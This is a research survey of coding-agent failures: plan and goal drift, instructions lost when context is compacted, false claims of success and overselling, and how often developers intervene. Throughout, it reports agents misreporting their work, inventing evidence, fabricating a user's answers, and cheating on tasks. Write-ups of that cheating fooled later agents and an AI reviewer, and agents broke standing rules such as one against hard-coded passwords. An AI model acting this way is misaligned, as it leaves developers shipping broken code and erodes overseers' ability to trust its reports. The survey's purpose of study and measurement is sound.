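A fresh session can also help a strong model that has become too narrowly focused. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol spent 8.2 hours rebuilding a program called delta. In the next hour, it passed no more tests than before, and 52 of its 55 comparisons with the original program were about syntax highlighting, which was relevant to only one of the 173 hidden tests it was failing. Two fresh sessions that started from the same code checked many features and passed more tests within half an hour. On two other projects, the old session kept improving, and a fresh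 one led early by only about half a point.

Clearing the conversation doesn't remove mistakes from the files. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over tasks in which another agent had entered a wrong value. When the researchers changed the history to show the right value but left the mistake itself in place, the models got 44% of the next targets right, down from 50%. With a truthful note about the mistake and the correct value, they got 66% right, compared with 51% with an uninformative note.

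The developer also has to decide when to give up on a session. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends restarting when corrections no longer change how the agent understands the task, for example when it keeps editing files it chose under an abandoned plan. It also warns that an inaccurate summary will carry the old mistake into the new session. If the developer of the hotel website asks a fresh agent to "fix the time-zone bug", the agent will start with the same wrong diagnosis. A better request would describe the wrong number of nights and list the repairs that have already failed.

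## Plan drift

Developers also complain that agents drift from the agreed plan. This complaint covers several different failures, all distinct from correction loops, in which the agent is still working on the agreed problem.

Suppose the hotel's developer wants to let guests change their booking dates. The developer and the agent agree on a plan to write a function that checks whether the room is free, add a form to the booking page, and write tests for both. The developer also tells the agent not to change the pricing code.

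Plan drift occurs when an agent departs from an agreed plan without new information or the user's approval to justify it. For example, the agent might write the function and the form but never write the tests. Goal drift is a departure from the objective itself, whether or not the agent keeps to the plan. An agent that spends the rest of the session restyling the booking page has drifted from the goal.

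The rule about the pricing code is a standing instruction, not a step in the plan, so the agent can complete every step and still break the rule.

The developer would want some departures from the plan. For example, the agent may find that the program already has a function for checking free rooms, tell the developer, and use that function instead of writing a new one.

### Four cases

An agent can keep to its plan or leave it, and in either case its work may or may not serve the goal:

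| | The work serves the goal | The work doesn't serve the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps to the plan | It writes the function, form and tests as agreed | It learns that guests no longer see this booking page, but adds the form to it anyway |
| The agent leaves the plan | It reuses an existing function, or it swaps the agreed date library for another | It restyles the page |

Reusing the existing function is a justified adaptation, but swapping the date library for no reason is plan drift, even if the feature works. The developer may have chosen that library for a reason the agent can't see, such as another program that depends on it.

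An agent asked to let guests change their dates might plan to add a form to a page. If it learns that nobody sees that page but adds the form anyway, it has kept to the plan but let the plan replace the objective, which is goal drift. An agent that added the form without learning this would have made an ordinary planning error.

The definitions fit all four cases, but to apply them, a reviewer has to know what the agent had learned when it departed from the plan and what the user had approved, as well as the plan and the finished code. Most studies measure something simpler. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), the model that grades a run accepts a revised plan as the new standard if the revision was necessary. Other studies compare the agent's actions with its first plan, or with a plan it did not help write, so some good adaptations lower its score.

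### Following a plan from the harness

SWE-agent, a research harness, gives the agent a four-phase plan for fixing a bug: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, edit the code, and validate the fix with new tests. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs to see how closely agents followed this plan. They used GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, and also ran each model with no plan and with several altered plans.

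Their compliance score combines three numbers, each between 0 and 1:

- Coverage is the share of the planned phases that appear in the run.
- Order is the share of the planned phases that appear in the right order, going by when each first occurs.
- Fidelity falls when the agent does kinds of work that the plan doesn't mention. It is the number of planned phases divided by that number plus the number of unplanned kinds.

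The score is the geometric mean of the three:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

The six-step hotel repair would score only about 0.58 for compliance, although the agent fixed the bug. The agent found the code and edited it but wrote no new tests, so coverage and order are both 2/4. It also ran the project's existing tests, which the plan doesn't mention, so fidelity is 4/5. The score measures how closely a run matches a prescribed sequence of steps, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the agent drifted.

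Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan significantly more closely in the runs where they fixed the bug. DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear difference, and GPT-5 mini followed the plan slightly more closely in the runs that failed. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy problems and kept closer to the plan on hard ones, which looks more like sensible adaptation than drift.

All four models solved fewer problems without a plan. But each also solved some problems without a plan that it had failed to solve with one, and for 4 to 16 problems per model, this difference remained after the researchers accounted for chance variation. In those cases, the agent following the plan wrote a faulty reproduction test and kept changing its fix to pass that test. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and wrote the correct fix.

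Liu and colleagues conclude that agents do worse with a bad plan than with no plan. When they removed the validation phase from the plan, GPT-5 mini's success rate fell sharply, probably because the agent no longer caught its own faulty fixes. The evidence from DeepSeek-R1 is weaker because, with the reproduction phase removed, the model wrote tool requests in the wrong format on 349 of the 497 problems. Its sharp drop in success rate may therefore have had little to do with the quality of the plan.

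Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, but compliance with the plan clearly improved only for DeepSeek-V3. Liu and colleagues say the reminders stopped agents from exploring unrelated folders. Their compliance score would count that exploration as part of finding the code, so it may have missed the drift that the reminders prevented.

### Plans that agents write themselves

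Plans that agents write themselves are closer to the kind developers complain about. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three small open models from 2026 write a plan for each task and then carry it out in an ordinary agent loop. The plan was in the context, but nothing forced the models to follow it. A rule-based checker then tested whether every planned step appeared in the right order, allowing extra actions in between.

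On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept to its whole plan in 25.4% of runs, Qwen3.6-35B in 23.5% and Gemma-4-26B in 12.1%. The models kept to longer plans less often. Qwen kept to 47.9% of its shortest plans, 22.3% of those with four or five steps, and 5.9% of those with eight to ten.

That decline could occur even if agents don't lose track of a plan as they go. An agent with a 75% chance of carrying out each step properly, however far into the plan it is, would complete 42% of three-step plans, 24% of five-step plans and 8% of nine-step plans, which is close to Qwen's results.

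The checker was also strict and failed a run for a single skipped or reordered step, even if the agent had a good reason. On 100 runs from a simulation of household chores, it agreed only modestly with two human reviewers (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But the reviewers agreed with each other barely more, with a kappa of 0.35, so people can also disagree about whether an agent followed its plan.

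Having a plan in the context did little to raise success rates on the software tasks. DeepSeek solved 36.0% with a plan and 38.4% without one, Gemma did about equally well either way, and Qwen improved from 17.9% to 22.3%. When the harness split the job into parts and assigned them in the planned order, all three did better, and DeepSeek reached 44.2%. That harness also organised the work differently, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of plan drift.

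### Long builds in late 2026

The best evidence on current models comes from much longer jobs. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had agents build browser games from scratch, using a written specification and reference images. The benchmark has 108 tasks, and a build takes about a thousand model calls on average, during which the harness compacts the context several times. The agents were GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, Kimi K3 in Kimi CLI, and GLM-5.3 in Zcode.

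The researchers divided each run into quarters and randomly sampled up to eight operations from each quarter, about 8% of all operations. An operation is a step in which the agent does real work, such as editing a file. A language model judged whether each sampled operation still served the task (goal retention) and whether it followed the plan the agent had made before coding (plan adherence). Both rates exclude operations that the model couldn't judge.

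Over whole runs, goal retention was 100% for GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3, 99.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 96.1% for Kimi K3. GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on both measures in every quarter of the largest tasks. The other two models with published quarterly figures varied more:

| Largest tasks | First quarter | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, goal retention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
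| GPT-6.1 Sol, plan adherence | 100% | 100% | 96.2% | 91.4% |
| Kimi K3, goal retention | 84.5% | 94.0% | 98.8% | 96.2% |
| Kimi K3, plan adherence | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% |

Kimi K3 did worst at the start, not at the end as it would if it gradually forgot its goal. In many of its violations, it broke a rule about how to work, for example by starting to code when told only to plan. Excluding these violations raises its goal retention over all builds from 96.1% to 99.3%.

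GPT-6.1 Sol departed from its first plan late in the largest builds. Nearly all of the work outside the plan still served the goal, and most of it was scope approved after the agent wrote the plan, so Bai and colleagues call the departure adaptation. However, the pipeline was fully automated, so this approval may not resemble a developer's decision.

The measurements also have important limits. The reviewer was a language model, and when a second model rechecked a fifth of the operations, the two agreed on the goal labels 92.3% of the time. They would have agreed about 86% of the time by chance, because nearly all the operations were labelled as on track. Sampling can also miss short lapses. If an agent spent ten operations on something it shouldn't have touched, an 8% sample would miss all ten about 43% of the time.

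The method is even weaker at detecting omissions. The reviewers judged only the operations that the agent performed, so an agent that skipped its planned tests could still score 100% for plan adherence. Oota and colleagues' checker penalises omissions, which may explain much of the gap between 91% or more in one study and 25% or less in the other, though the models and tasks also differ.

The conditions also favoured the agents. Each agent had a detailed specification of 2,500 to 5,100 words, and the instructions called for a written plan, a lasting record of progress and reviews against the specification. No user changed the request halfway through or gave a casual instruction that existed only in the conversation. The high scores show that current agents can stay on a fixed goal for hours with this support. But even the best agent earned only 64.7 out of 100 for how well its games worked.

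### Goal drift under pressure

Experiments on goal drift usually give an agent a reason to abandon its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave the agent a goal, such as maximising profit, and over 30 rounds it received news and emails that favoured an opposing goal, such as cutting emissions. None of the messages contained a direct instruction to switch goals.

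The researchers compared each run with one that had no such pressure. If φ is the share of the available money that the agent put into stocks that fit its goal, then

drift = φ(no pressure) − φ(pressure)

and they counted any negative result as zero. An agent that invests 80% of its money in suitable stocks without pressure and 60% with it has a drift score of 0.2.

When the instructions only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Scores fell significantly when the instructions described this as the agent's only goal and told it to ignore the other one. A human fund manager might also reconsider after enough complaints from investors, so the higher scores partly reflect an unclear mandate.

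Agents could also drift by doing nothing. In another version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions, which meant selling the polluting stocks it had bought. Failing to sell them counted as drift. Agents drifted more the longer they had pursued profit.

Newer models resist this pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reports essentially no drift over the same 30 rounds for GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several other models, though the older GPT-4o mini still drifted.

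The researchers then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 rounds and had the newer models take over for another ten. Gemini 2.5 Flash (without reasoning) and Qwen3-235B continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the study's experiments on the fund. Recovery-Bench had similarly found that, in coding, the record of a weaker agent's failed attempt made the next agent do worse.

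Some of this inherited drift may have come from confusion about the instructions. GPT-5 mini recovered fully once the researchers stated that the whole budget included stocks the fund already held. Most of the models also recovered when they took over a simulated emergency-room queue, a simpler task.

An agent can also err by sticking to an old goal after being given a new one. In another test, the researchers had a model pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote its original instructions to make cutting emissions the goal, much as a user might change course. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched.

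Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) extended the study of goal drift to programming in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. Agents in the OpenCode harness completed 12 coding tasks in a row under a rule in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that the harness keeps in the context. The code included comments with arguments against the rule. They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, with ten runs per condition.

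One rule required agents to use a stored login check, which is faster than repeating the check for each sensitive operation. The comments gave reasons to repeat it. GPT-5 mini broke the rule in none of its runs at first, but in all of them by the ninth task. Claude Haiku 4.5 never broke this rule, though it increasingly broke one that required it to write passwords into the code. When the rules favoured security and the comments favoured speed or convenience, the agents rarely broke the rules.

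Under the definitions used here, the agents broke a standing instruction but kept to the goal, because they were still building the features they had been asked for. Some of those breaches may have been reasonable. One comment, for example, claimed that auditors had found a critical privacy problem and that legal fines could follow. A careful programmer who read that would probably stop and ask, which the study counted as neither obeying nor breaking the rule.

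The comments can't explain every breach, because GPT-5 mini and Grok also broke the password rule more often over time when the code contained no opposing comments. In a second check, a language model looked for deliberate violations in these cases and found none, so the agents may simply have failed to apply the rule.

### Rules that disappear in compaction

An agent can also break a rule because compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, left the rule out. Each summary is based on the one before, so a rule missing from one is usually missing from later ones.

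*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of a user's rules were missing from the summaries that agents wrote during compaction. The agents had to rebuild an existing program under three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Across the models, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and two after the tenth.

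The summarising instructions had explicitly called for constraints that should persist. Codex's own instructions are similar, according to the text printed in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026). Salle and colleagues suggest that a model's summary focuses on what the model needs to continue the task. The summary may therefore omit constraints, because the model can continue without them, though not correctly.

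They also examined 44 real coding sessions from Claude Code, which contained 269 instructions from users. The next summary left out 19% of them overall, but some kinds were far more likely to go missing:

| Kind of instruction | Share missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

The hotel developer's request to leave the pricing code alone belongs in the last row. If the summary omits that request, the agent can't recover it from the project's files, whereas it could still find the half-built booking form there.

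A summary can also alter a plan without deleting anything. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that a summary restates the agent's situation in a new voice, which can change what seems settled. For example, if the agent had written that another date library might be worth trying, the summary could present this as a decision to switch. The agent would then depart from the agreed plan because it followed the summary.

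These studies show that instructions disappear, but not how often agents then break them. In the rebuilding tasks, the agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction, so a missing rule can't have been the original cause. Salle and colleagues didn't measure what happened after the omissions in the real sessions. A normal benchmark score wouldn't reveal the problem either, because Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same however often the harness compacted their context.

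A standing instruction in a file such as AGENTS.md is less likely to be lost in compaction, because OpenCode puts it back into the context alongside the summary. But GPT-5 mini broke its rule about login checks even though the rule was in that file throughout.

### Abandoning a plan and misapplying it

An agent may also follow its plan but apply it to the wrong thing. In one of the failed runs described earlier, GPT-5 built the requested website in the wrong folder. Reminding it of the plan wouldn't have helped, because it was already following the plan.

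In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) tried to separate by experiment abandoning a plan ("commitment drift") from applying it to the wrong object ("binding drift"). The agent played unfamiliar puzzle games. A conventional program stored the agent's plan and supplied it when the model chose an action, and another component kept each goal linked to the object it concerned. Arjmandi could switch off either the program or the component.

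Removing the stored plan raised the agent's rate of abandoning its plan from 0 to 1.00, the maximum, but left the rate of misapplication at 0. Switching off the links between goals and objects changed neither rate.

The rise to 1.00 is unsurprising, because the agent with no stored plan never saw the plan it was measured against. The software worked out in the background what the plan would have been and compared the agent's actions with it. The figure also comes from only one game and two usable runs, and the agent completed no levels in any of the study's 52 runs.

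The experiment couldn't show misapplication because ordinary code controlled which object each action affected. The distinction between losing a plan and misapplying it is still useful for diagnosis. Storing the plan outside the conversation may help an agent that has lost it, while an agent working in the wrong folder needs a check on where it is.

### Which complaints describe drift?

Few of the complaints from developers describe goal drift. Vanik's agent broke a standing instruction by using abbreviated variable names, which the instruction file banned. The agent at iximiuz Labs left out an explicitly requested check on nicknames and still reported success. Leaving out the check was plan drift if the check was part of an agreed plan, and reporting success was a separate failure. Lynch's agent stopped for the night to ask about a branch name, but it hadn't drifted.

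The clearest case of goal drift so far in this report is that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, which declared a simulated vending business closed. In late 2026, four capable agents almost always stayed on their goal through builds lasting hours. The newest models in the pressure experiments date from 2025, so it isn't known whether current models still inherit drift from another agent's history.

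Plan drift is harder to judge than error correction. Small open models from 2026 often skip or reorder steps of their own plans, but nobody has established how many of those departures were unjustified. Most of GPT-6.1 Sol's departures were approved, but the method used to find this would have missed skipped steps.

The evidence for plan drift is strongest for agents breaking instructions about how to work. Kimi K3 broke such instructions in late 2026, and models from earlier that year often left them out of their summaries. None of these studies tested a coding agent with a Claude model newer than Opus 4.6, so it is still unclear whether the models behind many current complaints about Claude Code drift in these ways.

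## Claims of success that are false

An agent can skip a planned step or leave an error unfixed and still report that the work is finished. This does more harm than reporting the failure honestly, because the agent stops looking for errors and the developer sees no reason to step in. In the basic agent loop, the false report also ends the turn.

Suppose the agent repairing the hotel's booking program can't get the last of the twelve tests to pass. If it reports the failure, the developer knows where to start, but if it reports that all twelve pass, the developer may put the same broken code on the live site.

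A false report can also mislead other agents. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, draws mostly on work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long unattended jobs. Agents that continued a project typically didn't point out an earlier agent's cheating, probably in part because the earlier agent's write-up had convinced them. Occasionally a write-up fooled even an AI reviewer told to look for that exact kind of cheating.

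### Three kinds of false report

Suppose the agent finishes with the message "The bug is fixed and all twelve tests pass." The message could be misleading for different reasons:

| Kind | What the agent did | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | It ran the tests on the finished code and they all passed, but no test covers a stay over New Year, which still comes out wrong | A passing test run after the last edit |
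| Unverified claim | It saw the tests pass, then tidied the function and didn't run them again | A passing test run, but only before the last edit |
| Invented evidence | It never ran the tests, or ran them and saw one fail | No test run, or a failing one |

The unverified claim may be true, since tidying a function usually doesn't break anything. It is still misleading because the developer will take it for a test result.

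A developer can spot an unverified claim or invented evidence by reading the log. But an honest mistake leaves the same log as a real success, so it is exposed only when someone runs a check that the agent didn't think of, or when a user runs into the bug.

Invented evidence can be elaborate, like the video that Codex staged for Luu. Zhao and colleagues found invented evidence in about a quarter of the failed runs they studied.

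It is much harder to establish whether an agent meant to mislead. Agents occasionally admit in their reasoning that a claim is false, but the user often can't see that reasoning. It is more practical to sort these cases by what the agent had seen before it made the claim.

### When the check contains the same mistake

Running tests doesn't help much if the agent misunderstood the task before writing them. Suppose a hotel lets guests change their dates until 48 hours before check-in, which is at 3 pm. The agent takes this to mean two calendar days, so its code lets a guest arriving on 10 June make changes throughout 8 June. It then writes a test that passes if a change on 8 June goes through.

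At 8 pm on 8 June, check-in is only 43 hours away, so the program should refuse. The test still passes because it contains the same error as the code, so the agent can't find the error by rerunning it.

Liu and colleagues saw something similar with real bugs, where agents kept changing a fix to satisfy their own faulty test. Turing's *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (August 2026) describes this as a common failure among strong agents. Turing sells training and evaluation data to AI developers and contributed tasks to the benchmark, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that agents need better checks.

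Turing tested ten combinations of model and harness, including GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code. Each combination made eight attempts at each of the 45 hardest tasks in Turing's set. Turing classified 2,980 failures, excluding those caused by the harness or by faulty tests. In 65.4% of them, the agent had run its own checks, read them as passing and declared success.

| What went wrong | Share of failures | How often the agent claimed success after a passing check |
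|---|---|---|
| Misread the problem | 38.4% | 65% |
| Left out a stated requirement | 28.8% | 60% |
| Missed a numerical target | 22.1% | 77% |
| Broke when operations overlapped or ran again | 9.0% | 67% |
| Failed to deliver a usable result | 1.8% | 0% |

One task involved a database that keeps several copies of its data. When a user deletes an entry, the database keeps a marker so a copy that missed the deletion can't bring the entry back. The agent never consulted the markers, and a deleted entry returned. The agent had reported that "all 14 end-to-end tests pass", but none of those tests involved a copy that had missed a deletion.

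In another task, a program had to produce the same output no matter how it divided its work into parallel jobs. The agent ran the program 100 times and got identical output, but the program had divided the work the same way in every run.

Turing also compared attempts that passed the benchmark's tests with attempts that failed:

| What the agent did | Passing attempts | Failing attempts |
|---|---|---|
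| Ran a check | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Claimed success | 80.6% | 84.3% |
| Hedged or mentioned a gap | 7.1% | 3.7% |

If half of all attempts passed, only 49% of those where the agent claimed success would have passed. An agent that mentioned a gap was more likely to have passed than one that didn't.

These figures may not hold for easier work. An agent can usually fix the errors that its own tests expose, so a set of very hard tasks will contain many errors that those tests miss. The comparison also pools ten very different agents. If the weakest ones check constantly and still fail, they could hide a link between checking and success in stronger agents.

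Turing reports that the causes of failure were much the same across all ten agents. Its labelling method would produce some of this similarity by itself. Turing labelled each failure according to the trap that reviewers had identified in the task, so two agents that failed the same task would often get the same label.

Turing argues that more checking isn't enough when the agent bases both its solution and its check on the same misreading of the task. That fits the 38.4% of failures in which the agent misread the problem. But in another 51%, the agent left out a stated requirement or missed a stated target. In a forecasting task, for example, the agent reported "2,400 rows, no nulls, sensible levels" without checking whether its forecast error was below the required limit. The agent might have caught this on its own by going through the instructions line by line. Turing didn't test any remedies,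 so it's unclear how many of these failures a more careful check would prevent.

An agent can truthfully report that its patch passed every test, even tests written by someone else, and still leave the developer with work to do. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of open-source projects judged whether they would accept agents' patches. On average, their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the score from SWE-bench's automated tests. That gap is already adjusted for the strictness of the maintainers, who accepted only 68% of a set of human patches that the projects had adopted. Some rejections concerned the quality of the code rather than whether it worked.

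### How often agents oversell their work

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study by the AI research lab Transluce, posted on LessWrong, looked at how agents report on their work in ordinary use rather than on difficult benchmark tasks set by strangers. Transluce examined 4,788 sessions from *SWE-chat*, a dataset that automatically collects open-source developers' sessions from public repositories, and 3,627 sessions from its own use of coding agents.

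Transluce looked for overselling, meaning reports that would give a reasonable user too favourable a picture of the work when the agent had the means to give an accurate one. Claude Opus 5 judged each session by written rules:

1. List what the agent told the user about the work.
2. Look in the log for evidence for or against each claim.
3. Flag a claim if the log contradicts it, or if the agent claimed to have confirmed something it never checked.
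4. Drop the flag if the agent disclosed that particular gap, or if an accurate report would have required knowledge it didn't have.

The judge also marked a case as severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as an untested change going live. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against the verdict in every severe case and could overturn it.

In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a plan, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up the user's choices and saved them in a file of agreed decisions. The user then asked "where the answers actually came from". In a milder case, an agent listed a new sidebar link as "Verified working" although it had never seen the page, which was behind a login.

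The judge found overselling in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of Transluce's own. Severe cases occurred in 1.8% and 0.1% of sessions, respectively. The 34.7% figure should be interpreted cautiously.

A session counts as overselling if it contains a single misleading claim, even a minor one that the agent later corrects. If each session contained ten claims, each with the same independent chance of being misleading, a chance of about 4% per claim would produce overselling in 34.7% of sessions. Long sessions give the agent more opportunities to say something misleading, so the rate depends on how people work as well as on the model.

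Transluce designed its checks mainly to avoid false alarms among the severe cases, and it didn't use the second model to review the milder verdicts. The 1.8% figure for severe cases is therefore better supported than the 34.7% figure. It may be too low, though, because Transluce counted a case as severe only if the log alone could prove it.

Undetected omissions probably lower both figures. Transluce found omissions harder to detect than false statements because the judge had to check the whole session to find them.

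These rates also don't measure how often finished work was wrong. An agent that claimed to have tested a page when it hadn't would count as overselling, even if the page worked. The agent that misunderstood the hotel's 48-hour rule would not count, because its report matches its log. Many of the confident failures in Turing's data would probably pass Transluce's test for the same reason, so the two studies mostly measure different problems.

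The results are weak evidence about the newest models. Opus 4.6 accounted for 78% of the SWE-chat sessions and oversold its work in 34.5% of those. The rate was 62.2% for Haiku 4.5 and 17.4% for Opus 4.7, the newest model listed, but these rates come from only 37 and 46 sessions. Transluce warns against comparing models because people used them for different tasks. The gap between SWE-chat and Transluce's own sessions is also hard to interpret, because the users, the tasks and perhaps the models differed.

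### What system cards measure

AI companies test new models for dishonest reporting and publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a release. The largest improvement is in summaries of code. Digital Applied (2026), quoting the June card for Claude Fable 5, gives a dishonest-summary rate of 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet is a less capable line of models than Fable, so the gap reflects differences in size and cost as well as progress over time. Sonnet 4.6 also oversold its work in 39.6% of its SWE-chat sessions, but the two tests are so different that neither figure can be used to check the other.

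Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that the model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task. This result comes from an automated audit using simulated scenarios.

The same card describes the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When it rated the harm as low, it more often followed instructions to lie. A model can therefore report its own work more honestly while becoming less honest in another way.

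Anthropic acknowledges that the audit had limited coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together, the conditions in which Greenblatt saw many of the misleading reports. The tests also focused on the model itself rather than on products such as Claude Code, so they don't measure the harness's effect.

Later that month, Anthropic widened its tests to include longer tasks and impossible ones. Impossible coding tasks are useful for testing honesty because any report of success must be false. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best overall audit scores to date. Those scores combine many kinds of behaviour, so they don't show how much more honest its coding reports became.

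A card that reports good averages can also include revealing failures. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that in most of Anthropic's examples of that model falling short of a human researcher, the model fabricated something, failed to follow instructions, skipped checks that would have taken little effort, or ignored corrections.

### Did the agent know?

Greenblatt thinks these false claims of success come mainly from training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can't distinguish finished work from work that only looks finished, the model learns to produce both.

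A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest report of unfinished work earns 0.3 points. A false claim of success earns 1 point if the grader believes it and nothing if the grader catches it. If the grader catches a share *q* of false claims, each one earns an average of

1 − *q*

The false claim then pays better than the honest report unless the grader catches more than 70% of such claims.

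Several of Greenblatt's observations fit this account. Opus 4.5 tended to skip the harder parts of a job, particularly when it was hard to tell whether it had finished them. In its reports, it often listed everything it had done and played down what it hadn't. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also found that some exercises had accidentally rewarded guessing login details, and that related cheating spread to exercises outside the training set.

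Greenblatt also found that when an agent was asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically said at once that it hadn't. The agent may have had this information all along, or it may have found the gap only when the question prompted it to review its work. Asking the same question after completed jobs would show whether the agent was recognising unfinished work or just answering no because it was questioned.

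The simpler explanation for a false claim of success is that the agent never noticed the error. Patel and colleagues found that agents often miss defects that they could repair. An agent that can't distinguish good work from bad will claim success about equally often for both, as Turing's agents did. But a model trained to claim success regardless of the quality of its work would produce the same pattern, so that result is consistent with both explanations.

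Cases where the agent had already seen evidence of failure are more informative. At iximiuz Labs, the agent skipped the tests for the nickname check and then reported success. An unnoticed error can't explain that, or why an agent would report a test result it never received. Rewards for apparent success are a better explanation, although models also make things up when they have nothing to gain. In Turing's misread tasks, the agent ran a real check and believed the result, so an unnoticed error is enough to explain the false claim.

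The two causes can also work together. Rewarding a model for looking finished does little to encourage it to search for tests that its work might fail, so it will notice fewer errors. Researchers could separate the two causes by training two copies of a model on the same tasks and penalising only one for claims that its log doesn't support. If that copy made fewer false claims but missed just as many errors, the rewards would be responsible for the difference in reporting.

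Greenblatt doesn't think the agents are deliberately sabotaging anything, and hasn't seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie. In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, but was less confident that overselling would decline than that agents would stop quitting early for no good reason.

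## How often developers intervene, and why

When an agent misses an error or falsely reports success, the developer has to find the problem and step in. In studies of ordinary work, developers intervened in about 5% to 50% of exchanges with an agent. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

### Five kinds of involvement

While an agent builds the hotel's new form for changing booking dates, the developer might do any of these things:

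| Act | Example | Is it evidence that the agent failed? |
|---|---|---|
| Approving | Lets the agent run the tests | No |
| Answering a question | Says whether guests can change dates after check-in | Usually not, unless the question was needless |
| Interrupting | Stops the agent while it is editing the pricing code | Sometimes, but the developer may just have seen enough |
| Correcting | Points out that the form accepts dates in the past | Usually, unless the developer forgot to mention something or had a change of mind |
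| Taking over | Rewrites the form by hand | Often, but the job may simply be quicker to do by hand |

Only the last three are interventions, because only they stop, correct or replace the agent.

Developers also intervene by refusing to approve an agent's actions or plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The 97% is poor evidence that the agent's actions were sound, since Anthropic suspects that many users approve them by reflex. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

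Developers may also reject a good plan because seeing it written out shows them that they want something else. Less work is wasted if they find this out before the agent writes any code.

It can also be unclear whether a user's message is a correction. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users from recorded sessions, doesn't count a message as pushback if it answers the agent's question or adds information the agent couldn't have had. Clarifications can outnumber corrections. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), users intervened 29 times while agents translated the programs. Ten interventions clarified the task, and only six corrected an agent that had gone off track.

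A lack of intervention doesn't mean that the agent succeeded. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests that GitHub's Copilot agent opened between August and November 2025. In 58% of them, no developer sent the agent further instructions. Projects accepted 62% of these, compared with 78% of the pull requests where a developer gave feedback. Developers may have commented on flawed work they thought was worth fixing and closed the rest without feedback.

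Some developers also fixed the code themselves, adding changes to 38% of the accepted pull requests that had no feedback to the agent. As a result, only about 22% of all the pull requests were accepted without feedback or code from a developer.

### Half of all prompts, or one in twenty?

The highest rate comes from *SWE-chat*, the collection of open-source developers' sessions that Transluce used to study overselling. Its September 2026 release has almost 18,000 sessions, about 69% of them from Claude Code. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against its work in 45.7%, for a total of 50.2%. (A turn is everything the agent does in response to one prompt.)

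*SWE-chat*'s first release, in April, had put the total at 44%. The increase probably doesn't mean agents got worse, because the rates in the September release stayed roughly level from January onwards. That release has about three times as many sessions, from 707 projects instead of 205.

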